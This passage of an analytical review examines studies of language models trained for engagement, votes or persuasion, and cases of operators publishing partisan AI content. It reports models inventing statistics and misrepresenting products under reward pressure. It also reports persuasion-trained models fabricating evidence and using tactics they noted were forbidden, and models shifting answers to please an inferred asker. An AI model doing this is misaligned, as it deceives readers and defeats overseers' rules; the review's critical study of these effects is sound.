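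The students were the study's closest match to ordinary readers, and their ratings give the least support to the claim that engagement training makes news more polarizing. Each of the 180 who gave usable answers read three different articles, one of each kind. They found the articles from both trained models more engaging than the originals, and rated the engagement-only articles 0.23 points more polarizing, a difference of about one standard error. Cheng and colleagues mark this difference as highly significant, but the standard deviation they report doesn't support that. The 0.43-point gap between the two trained models is about twice its standard error, so the evidence that the remedy worked is somewhat better than the evidence that the students noticed the original problem.

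### The price of restraint

A publisher that wants still less polarization can give restraint more weight, but the loss of engagement becomes large. Cheng and colleagues trained nine models with weights on restraint from 0.1 to 0.9. Over that range, the fitted polarization score fell by about 0.6 points and the engagement score by about 1.1.

The training data may be part of the reason. The training pairs for both goals came from GPT-4o-mini's more engaging and less engaging versions of articles. The less engaging version was usually also less polarizing, so a model that learned from these pairs to be less polarizing would also have learned to be somewhat duller. Pairs of equally engaging articles with different amounts of slant might have taught the model to be less polarizing with less loss of engagement.

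The starting model also matters, because the penalty for drift keeps the final model close to it. When the researchers started with a model that imitated less polarizing articles and then added engagement as the second goal, its articles were 0.78 points less polarizing than the originals and about equally engaging. By Gemini's ratings, a publisher could therefore reduce slant without losing engagement, but it would have to forgo the increase in engagement. Putting both goals in a prompt worked much less well than training. ChatGPT's articles hardly changed when the researchers told it to weigh the goals differently.

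The features that make writing engaging also seem to differ partly from those that make it divisive. Gemini rated the original articles on 12 features of style and content. A strong opening and a clear narrative were the best predictors of engagement, while provocative language and a lack of balance were the best predictors of polarization. Together, the 12 features explained 61% of the variation in polarization but only 16% of the variation in engagement. Gemini also rated the outcomes, so these figures may make the pattern look clearer than it is, but they suggest that a writer can leave out the provocation and keep much of what makes an article engaging.

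Cheng and colleagues also tested the reverse by training a model to rewrite centrist news in the style of left-leaning outlets. Gemini rated the rewrites more left-leaning and 1.5 points more engaging. They take this as further evidence that engagement and polarization move together. But they did not train a matching right-leaning model, so the result doesn't show whether the text seemed more engaging because of its left-wing slant, because it was slanted at all, or because a model had rewritten it.

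### Competing for simulated customers, voters and followers

GPT-4o-mini's more engaging articles reflected what it already associated with engaging writing. El and Zou instead trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on the choices of a simulated audience. Each model had about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each kind of text, El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested them on another 1,024.

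GPT-4o-mini simulated the 20 audience members. El and Zou trained some models only on the winning texts and trained others to predict the audience's reasons as well. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, biography or article. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for several kinds of harmful content.

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and reasons | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and reasons |
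|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

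The paper's best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase is worrying, but about 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check. Some of the other relative increases are based on only a few texts. For example, Llama's 39.8% increase in encouraging unsafe acts was a change from about 10 posts to 14.

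"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment, since GPT-4o looked only for numbers or statistics that were not in the source. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. The check would miss a false accusation that contained no number.

On social media, Llama's disinformation fell while Qwen's rose. It fell by 14.7% when Llama learned from winning posts alone and by 28.9% when it also learned the audience's reasons, even though both trained versions won more often than the untrained model. Winning over this audience therefore didn't require invented numbers. Untrained Llama invented numbers almost five times as often as untrained Qwen, but the gap had nearly closed by the end of training.

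### Mismatched figures in the abstract

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a gain in each of three markets with an increase in harm, and El and Zou repeat these pairs in the paper's listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In two of the markets, the gain and the harm come from different experiments.

| Gain and harm in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
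| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and reasons |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, winners and reasons | Qwen, winners only |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | Qwen, winners and reasons | Qwen, winners and reasons |

Correcting the pairs doesn't change the overall result much. The Llama model with 14.0% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points, close to the 6.3 in the abstract. In the election market, the Llama model that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language. The Qwen model whose harms appear in the abstract gained only 2.4 points.

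The gains are also easy to misread. "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests, whereas two equally good models would each win 50%. The simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, but real customers can also buy nothing, so a real shop could win 56% of such contests and sell no more than before.

### Votes as a reward, and the missing political measure

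El and Zou measured political language only in the election experiment, where the goal was itself political. They did not have GPT-4o check the sales pitches or social media posts for populist language or any other political slant. The experiments therefore show that a commercial reward can make false claims more common, but not that it makes text more partisan.

Even in the election experiment, the measure is loose. GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which candidates of either party might use. El and Zou's main example, however, is clearly partisan. The untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Two differently trained models produced this same phrase, which suggests that it came from the candidate's own biography.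 If so, training made the models more likely to select a partisan line that the biography already contained. The same could happen to a shop whose product descriptions or customer reviews contain a few political remarks.

The social media posts would be the easiest place to look for political influence as a side effect, because they summarize news and the models wrote them to get likes. El and Zou have released their simulated markets, so other researchers could rerun the experiment and label the posts for political slant. This would take little effort and be more informative than measuring invented numbers again.

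El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's system rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. The system filters by the subject of the training data, so it would stop an openly political project but probably not a shop whose model became partisan while being trained to sell jackets.

### How well simulated audiences stand in for people

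The 20 members of the simulated audience had short biographies based on characters, several of them from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the disillusioned actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They don't represent any electorate or customer base. The same model played all of them, and they may have had similar preferences as a result. El and Zou acknowledge that such an audience might prefer text simply because it resembles the model's style.

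The simulated users also had to like one of two posts, while real users usually scroll past both. Real readers may also know that a number is wrong and punish the writer for it, as El and Zou note, but the simulated users were unlikely to penalize an invented detail.

To test the effect of the audience, El and Zou repeated the experiments with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won more often with this audience too, but some of the harms disappeared. For Qwen, disinformation on social media fell by 11.9% with one training method and rose by 77.4% with the other. With the first audience, it had risen by 139.2% and 188.6%. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly on average. Only misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose in every combination of model, training method and audience.

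The second set of tests also gives a rough idea of how much the measurements vary by chance. Untrained Llama invented numbers in 7.8% of its posts in the first set and 5.9% in the second. It had not learned from either audience, so the gap of 1.9 percentage points must come from chance or from some difference in the testing. El and Zou found that training Llama for the first audience reduced its rate by 1.1 to 2.3 points, which is close to that gap and so may not be a real improvement. Qwen's largest increase, 3.1 points, is more convincing because its two untrained rates differed by only 1.0 point. The paper's margins of error mostly miss this variation because they come from running the same check three times.

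El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels on only 20 texts for each type of harm. They usually agreed with the model on 18 or more, but disagreed on four for encouragement of unsafe acts. Twenty texts are too few to establish the model's error rate. Because it flagged only 1–5% of texts, even a few mistakes per hundred could be as large as the effect.

The strongest evidence that the simulation resembles reality comes from the sales market. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one from untrained Llama and one from the version trained on winners and reasons. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. However, the statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, when they came from 38 people and 49 products.

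But the human test measured only which descriptions people preferred, not whether the preferred ones were misleading. People's tastes in electronics are also probably easier to imitate than their reactions to politics, where the same sentence can please one customer and offend another. An audience of film characters with no stated party can't reproduce that division.

### When persuasion is the reward

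In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to change beliefs rather than win attention, so the study doesn't test influence as a side effect. But it examines more closely than the other two studies how reward design changes a model's tactics and which safeguards still work after training.

The researchers used 1,221 criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, a London court. A small Qwen model acted as the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. At first, its only substantial reward was the change in the juror's estimate of the probability of conviction.

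With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10%, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics, the paper's term for methods such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror. They invented more facts when selling a house and giving nutrition advice too, although they had trained only on court cases.

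Misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in belief, but so were logical argument and some other acceptable tactics. A reward based only on the outcome does not favor the honest tactics over the dishonest ones. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' articles, a strong opening and a provocative phrase could both raise the engagement score.

Wei and colleagues compared several safeguards. One, a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, reduced misaligned tactics by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger before training, but the benefit faded as training rewarded results. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it. El and Zou's instructions to stay faithful to the source provided similarly weak protection.

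Changing the reward worked better. The new version was roughly

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics

where belief runs from 0 to 1. Each kind of forbidden tactic therefore cost as much as 30 percentage points of belief. Against a juror who started at 10%, three of them would cancel the reward for complete success. This penalty reduced misaligned tactics by more than half, but the change in belief then grew by only about a quarter during training. The best results came from first showing the model several hundred honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then applying the penalty. Misaligned tactics fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

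These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the same Qwen model set the penalties during training and counted the tactics afterwards. Any tactic it missed in training would probably be missing from the final count too.

Teaching the models to recognize fabricated claims made them almost perfect at the recognition test, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Models that received only persuasion training became worse at identifying their own fabrications. Asking an ad-writing model whether its copy has become slanted may therefore be a poor substitute for having someone else check.

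### What a direct test would need

These experiments make it plausible that a company could get more divisive text by asking or training a model to write for engagement. Cheng and colleagues measured the political change in the text but used ratings instead of readers' behaviour. El and Zou trained on choices but did not measure political slant where the goal was commercial. A direct test would train a writing model on real people's clicks or purchases and then measure the political slant of its output.

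GPT-4o-mini's lively articles differed from the originals both because a model had rewritten them and because it had been asked to make them engaging. Adding a third version for comparison, from a model told only to rewrite the article, would separate these effects. This matters because models can favour divisive posts or one political side even when nobody asks them for engagement.

The direction of the slant needs to be measured separately. Cheng and colleagues started with a newspaper that rarely leans right, so they could hardly have found a rightward drift. A test with left-wing, right-wing and non-political source texts could show whether engagement training pushes all text toward one side, exaggerates its existing slant, or makes it angrier without helping either party.

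The models in all three studies are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. A stronger model might find more ways to hold people's attention without attacking anyone. It might also be better at identifying which readers would welcome an attack, and write one only for them.

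## Political tilt from model defaults and user feedback

A language model can favour political content before anyone optimizes it for clicks. Developers train it on web text and on people's ratings of its answers, and either can give it a political tilt. If the jacket shop's model had that tilt from the start, its partisan advertisements might be weak evidence of what customers click on.

### Ranking posts without an engagement goal

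*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as rankers of social media posts. The researchers sampled 5,000 posts each from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received the text of 100 posts, without authors or like counts, and picked ten.

The researchers used six prompts. The neutral one began "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, be popular or viral, generate the most engagement, inform people, or start a debate. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of three models, three platforms and six prompts. The models selected 54,000 posts in total. The paper's figure of 540,000 selections counts every post they were choosing from.

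Each post had a polarization score from 0 to 1. The table shows how the selected posts differed from the pool, averaged over models and platforms.

| Prompt | Polarization score | Share of posts about news |
|---|---|---|
| Start a debate | +0.231 | +25 points |
| Neutral | +0.208 | +22 points |
| Engaging | +0.157 | +17 points |
| Informative | +0.149 | +13 points |
| General interest and popular, averaged | about +0.02 | +1 point |

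All three models tended to choose more polarized posts, and this preference was stronger under the neutral prompt than under the engaging one. A researcher who ran only the engaging prompt might have attributed the whole increase of 0.157 to engagement. The exact wording also matters. "Popular" and "engaging" sound like similar goals, but the preference was much weaker under the popular prompt. The paper's abstract reports the preference in every configuration, but its detailed results include a few small decreases under the general and popular prompts.

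Asking for engagement did make the selected posts more toxic. Also on a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.095 higher than in the pool under the engaging prompt and 0.087 lower under the informative one. Across all six prompts, it was almost the same as in the pool.

### Polarized posts or posts about news

Whether a post was selected explained an average of 5.5% of the variation in polarization scores (R² = 0.055), the largest share for any of the 13 features studied. By the paper's conversion formula, R² = d²/(d² + 4), this corresponds to a gap d of about half a standard deviation between selected posts and the pool.

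A bigger problem is that the polarization scores are almost interchangeable with the topic labels, which came from the same topic-classification model. The average polarization score was 0.45 on Twitter, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while the share of posts labelled as news and social concern was 45%, 78% and 82%, respectively. The table shows that the two also rise together from prompt to prompt.

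Much of the apparent preference for polarization could therefore be a preference for news over posts about daily life. The prompts may have encouraged this, since all six also included an instruction to rank posts "from most to least relevant". A feed with more news would probably be more political, but not necessarily more hostile or more favourable to one party. Comparing news posts only with each other, using human ratings of hostility, would help separate the two explanations.

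The same caution applies to the political lean that Pagan and colleagues found on Twitter. They had two other language models infer each author's politics and kept a label only if both agreed. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the posts in the pool and left-leaning authors wrote 17.9%. On average, selection raised the left-leaning share by 9.0 percentage points and lowered the right-leaning share by 4.2. Right-leaning authors would still have had about 39% of the selected posts, compared with 27% for left-leaning authors, although the paper describes the shift as inverting the platform's political composition.

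The left-leaning share rose by 14.4 points under the neutral prompt and hardly changed under the popular one. Under the engaging prompt, the right-leaning share rose by 3.6 points. Prompting for engagement may therefore have weakened the models' default lean. However, the Twitter data came from only 279 authors, so a few prolific left-leaning accounts that posted mostly about news could explain much of the result.

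These defaults could affect real feeds. In late 2025, X began using its Grok model to rank posts, and Bluesky has launched a tool that uses Claude to build feeds from users' descriptions. But deployed systems can also use engagement data and each person's history, which this test left out.

### Political lean in chatbots and reward models

Chatbots also tend to lean left when they answer political questions. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%.

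However, the lean can change. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Their default output was generally closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, which is slightly left-wing on economics but has moved right on crime. The models generally complied when the researchers told them to argue for or against a position.

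The default can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%. When asked to guess who had sent the questions without that claim, the models usually described a researcher or pollster, and they predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A seller that describes its customers in a prompt might therefore get slanted copy before it has collected any clicks.

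Reward models can lean politically too. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available models, trained on general human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the few political examples. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean varied by topic, and both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. GPT-3.5 wrote all the statements, so the scores may partly reflect how it phrased each side.

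The lean was usually stronger in larger reward models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in chatbots' agreement with German parties. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of different groups of Americans. The best match was with Southerners who had less formal education, so by this measure reward models do not simply side with the left.

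Part of a reward model's bias comes from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. These words don't correspond neatly to political parties, but the result suggests that a reward model trained on clicks could carry over preferences from its base model that no reader expressed.

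This matters because, under weak optimization, the change in slant depends on the covariance between slant f and the reward used in training. If r is the true click rate and r̂ is the reward model's prediction, that covariance has two parts:

Cov(f, r̂) = Cov(f, r) + Cov(f, r̂ − r)

The first part comes from readers and the second from the reward model's errors. If the reward model overestimates clicks on left-leaning jacket ads, training will push the writing model to the left even if readers are indifferent. A company could check for this by comparing predicted and actual clicks on slanted and neutral ads kept out of the training data.

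### When users choose a model by party

Users can also change a model's politics after release if the developer trains it on their feedback. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* how training on user feedback could make models partisan without any developer wanting it. If Democrats and Republicans choose different models, and each model learns from its own users, the models will move apart politically. Users then have more reason to choose by party, which can widen the gap.

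A companion experiment found evidence of the initial sorting in people. In it, 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems and then chose one. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. About 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred earlier.

The evidence that feedback makes models diverge politically comes from artificial users. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of a model on feedback from a group that was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second copy on feedback from a group with the reverse split. They used direct preference optimization on 500 survey questions, then tested both copies on 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely.

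| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 20.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.1% |

In all five runs for each model, the copy trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers. But the training signal was unrealistically strong, because every simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Democrats. A 52–48 split within the party was therefore treated as unanimous agreement. With gentler training, the two Qwen copies differed from each other on only 3–4% of the questions, as did the two Mistral copies.

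Some of the differences are also noise from training. The main experiment did not include two copies trained on the same mix of users, but a test on a smaller Qwen model came close. When both copies received feedback from the whole population, they still disagreed on 3.8% of the questions, compared with 31.9% when each had its own audience. Pooling feedback removed most of the divergence in this test, but the researchers ran it only once.

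### Whether the gap would keep growing

To study repeated rounds of choice and training, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four AI models on a political scale from −1 to 1. A user at position x chooses a model at position z with a probability proportional to

exp(−α × |x − z|)

so a higher α means that users care more about political fit. After each round, the model's position changes by

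η × (m − z) − λ × z

where m is the average position expressed in its users' feedback, η is how strongly training follows that feedback, and λ is the pull back toward neutral.

A model that starts slightly to the left attracts a slightly left-leaning audience. It moves further left only if that audience leans left by enough more than the model does to overcome the pull toward neutral. For small differences between models, the two rules imply that the gaps grow if

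α × A > 1 + λ/η

where A is the users' average distance from the centre. In the main simulation, A is about 0.41, λ is 0.01 and η is 0.05, so α must be above roughly 2.9. The researchers set it to 4, and the models did separate.

The researchers estimated α indirectly from the human experiment, getting four values of about 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, depending on the choice task and on how different they assumed the AI systems seemed to users. Only the highest value would make the gaps grow under these settings. People's habit of returning to the same model could lower the α needed for that growth. The simulation shows that a spiral is possible but doesn't establish that one is likely.

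No real data yet support the full loop. Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people would notice or care about the differences between their trained copies. The market also shows little sign of this loop so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics. Some newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are more openly political, but a deliberately conservative chatbot is not evidence of drift through feedback.

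People may also choose a model by its reputation rather than by what it writes. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. If Republicans prefer Grok anyway, its actual slant may have little effect on who uses it. The same survey found that users of all parties did not seem to want a chatbot that flattered their views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more users trusted models prompted to be neutral. Feedback from such users could move models toward the centre.

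### After ChatGPT arrived on a political forum

A model's tendency to agree with people could also affect politics without changing its average position. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* looks for this effect in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers compared the change in comments after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021. They scored slant from −1 to 1, using phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress used more often.

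Comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the left, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the right. Most comments are close to neutral on this scale, so by the paper's estimate the shift is equivalent to moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, roughly 1% of its average level.

The study's explanation is that people on the forum mostly answer those who agree with them, so AI-assisted replies that echo the post they answer reinforce existing views more often than they soften disagreements. These replies could also be politer than the ones people write themselves, which would explain why slant rose while toxicity fell.

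The researchers' weak point is their method of identifying AI-assisted comments, which was to take the 30% that a detector rated least likely to be written by a human. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although nine of the 12 months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. It must have misjudged many comments that people wrote themselves. Better evidence comes from less active users, whose comments became longer and more predictable after the release and also shifted most in slant.

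The 2022 midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so they could also explain the shift. The researchers found no similar shift when they moved the start date to the election or to earlier dates, which makes the election a less likely explanation. But the study had only one comparison year, so other events that winter could have contributed.

If ChatGPT did cause the change, it did so without training on Reddit clicks. But its agreeableness may come from earlier optimization. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and Shapira and colleagues showed that reward models can favour agreement with a user's mistakes. So the default that a shop starts with may already reflect training for people's approval.

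### Comparing a model with itself

To show that training on clicks caused a slant, a researcher has to compare the same model immediately before and after that training, using the same prompts and source texts. If 11% of the jacket shop's generated ads were partisan before training and 12% were partisan afterward, the training explains at most one percentage point. Another company's model that writes 5% partisan ads would be a misleading baseline, because the two models may have differed from the start.

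A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of training on advertisements regardless of how many clicks each one got. To remove these effects, the researcher could train another copy on the same texts with the click counts shuffled among them. If the partisan share rises from 8% to 12% with the real clicks and from 8% to 10% with shuffled ones, only about two of the four percentage points come from readers' behaviour. Törnberg and colleagues used this kind of check in their simulation, and reassigning feedback at random largely stopped the models from separating.

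Studies of other biases show why the choice of baseline model matters. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at each published stage of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The model showed bias in 17.8% of cases after its initial training on text. This share roughly doubled when its developers trained it to follow instructions, and later stages added more. A researcher who compared a click-trained Olmo with the earliest version would wrongly attribute all of these changes to click training.

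Researchers also disagree about which training stage most affects a model's politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of the resulting models. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which studied geopolitical questions, instead traced bias to training after the initial stage. The safest approach is to measure political bias in the exact version of the model the company is about to optimize.

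Experiments that change only the prompt need a plain prompt as their baseline. The neutral prompt in the ranking test also asked for relevance, so researchers should try several plain wordings. They should also keep any description of the audience the same. Otherwise, the model may adjust to its supposed readers, and researchers may mistake that for an effect of the engagement instruction.

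## Commercial operators who publish partisan AI content

In the best-documented cases outside the laboratory, a human operator optimizes the content by using AI to make videos or pictures cheaply, checking which ones get views, and making more like them. Partisan content can spread this way even if the model has no political lean and nobody has trained it on clicks.

### The "ghost creator" network

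*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) is an investigation by the news site Semafor into a network of YouTube channels, done with help from Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content. The channels presented paid actors as separate commentators, with names such as William, Omar and Victoria Foster. The actors read scripts that a language model appeared to have written or helped write. Most of the videos attacked Democrats, especially New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments.

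Riddance linked the channels partly by their wording. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that Riddance compared 622 transcripts and found 304 passages that two of the channels shared. The repetition shows that the channels shared scripts. It doesn't show that AI wrote them, though an AI detector rated one video's description as entirely machine-written. Most claims started from real news, but the titles often did not match the videos. One title described Mamdani as panicking over hotel closures, while the video claimed the opposite.

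One of the actors, Frank George, told Tani that he got the work through a broker called "Casgains". Casgains Academy is a YouTube channel about finance that Caleb Chan built as a student. Chan's newer company, Virelox, promised to make its clients' products go viral, and he credited it with promoting the AI startup Cluely. Virelox advertised for presenters on a casting site, and one listing offered $26 a video. Chan also wrote about experimenting on YouTube's ranking, and said that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, the software treated the subject as breaking news. Nobody has verified this or his claim to get billions of views a month.

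Tani found a Casgains dashboard through an ordinary Google search. It tracked several of the channels and labelled them "anti-Dem". The operator almost certainly knew the channels were partisan, because somebody had sorted them by whom they attacked. The label doesn't show whether that person cared about the attacks or only about view counts. The dashboard listed Victoria Foster's audience as 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55. Riddance found that the network's commenters overlapped substantially with the audiences of other right-leaning channels, so the videos probably catered to people who already disliked Democrats.

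### A presenter who changed sides

A bearded man called "Felmon" first appeared on Felmon's Talk Show, a channel that attacked Donald Trump. One video claimed that doctors had exposed signs of dementia in Trump. The channel's views fell, and it stopped posting in May 2026. A few weeks later, the same man was making daily videos about the Democrats' problems on New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel.

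Chan told Tani that Virelox had "zero affiliation" with New York Reports and did not know who ran it. That may be true, since an actor for hire can find another employer. William's page of links led to an anti-Trump channel, Felmon's Talk Show, and another channel's website named Omar and Felmon as its founders. If Chan's company ran Felmon's Talk Show, it published attacks on both parties, whoever owned New York Reports. These connections are suggestive, but Tani does not include Felmon's Talk Show in his list of channels from the dashboard.

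Chan also said that Virelox did not work for campaigns, ideological organizations or paying clients, took no political sponsorship and used no AI-generated presenters. He described a team of more than 50 people, including scriptwriters. Virelox could still have used AI to write scripts, and Chan had earlier written that he relied heavily on AI to create two channels a day. Tani found no political client, but George described the videos as paid advertisements and said he did not know who was paying for them. The evidence that Virelox had no client is therefore mainly Chan's own statement.

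YouTube then removed 20 channels, including all 13 that Semafor had named, for breaking its spam rules. In Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026), Chan confirmed the details of the investigation but presented himself as politically motivated. He wrote that his studio had published "detailed exposés of hypocritical socialists like Mamdani".

This makes the case less clear than it first appeared. Chan may believe what he wrote, and he could hold those views and also publish them because they pay. But the most likely explanation is still that he didn't care about the politics. He had moved through stock tips, bodybuilding videos and app promotion before politics began to get him large audiences, and he gave the political explanation only after YouTube had removed the channels, when it could help him present himself as a victim of bias.

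### Emily Hart

A 22-year-old medical student in India used AI image generators to create Emily Hart, a young, blonde, Trump-supporting nurse on Instagram, Ej Dickson reported in WIRED in April 2026. The student, who uses the pseudonym Sam, told his story in KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. He wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States, and said that part-time work in India would have paid about $100 a month for four hours a day. He first tried an Indian persona, then chose an American one because Americans were more willing to tip.

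Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped Sam, an Indian medical student, choose the politics of his AI influencer, Emily Hart. The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) reports that WIRED reviewed a transcript in which Gemini warned him that a generic attractive woman would face too much competition. From the options Sam gave it, Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche", saying that conservatives, especially older American men, often had more money to spend and were more loyal. IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* adds that, by Sam's account, Gemini called this niche a "cheat code".

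Google replied that Sam had asked how to reach people with particular political beliefs and that Gemini had answered him. The dispute matters because it concerns who introduced politics. If Sam asked only how to earn more and Gemini proposed conservatives, the chatbot turned a commercial goal into a partisan plan. If conservatives were already on Sam's own list, it helped him choose between markets. Either way, the reported reasons were commercial. The first four or five messages Sam received also pointed to a conservative audience, since they came from pro-Trump men who he said were in their 60s and 70s.

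He then studied what Trump supporters posted and wrote captions against immigration and abortion every day. More divisive captions got more engagement. Critics' angry reactions also spread the posts, Sam explained in The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes 'Dumb' MAGA Men With AI Model*. He earned money from MAGA T-shirts, tips and subscriptions to explicit AI-generated pictures on another site.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from politics. Sam also inserted a split-second picture of Emily in a swimsuit into some videos so that viewers would replay them. He said this raised views from a few hundred to between 10,000 and 50,000. The red MAGA cap also served to hide the image generator's mistakes with her hair. Sam's figures also vary a good deal. He told WIRED that every video was getting millions of views.

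Sam also made a liberal version, with dyed red hair and a nose ring, and it failed. He concluded that liberals were better at recognizing AI, but this was a poor test because Dickson thought the liberal persona was less developed. People who saw her called her "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI content. Sam mocked Trump's supporters in private and sold them opinions he rejected, then tried to sell to liberals as well. He had political preferences, but they did not determine what he published, so in practice he was an indifferent operator. Instagram banned the account in February 2026 for "fraudulent" activity.

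### An operator who said he did not understand his own videos

The closest case to an unaware operator is a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. The page published anti-Muslim material for a British audience, including an AI-generated video of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in Islamic dress. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) reports that he earned about $1,500 a month from the page. He also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran.

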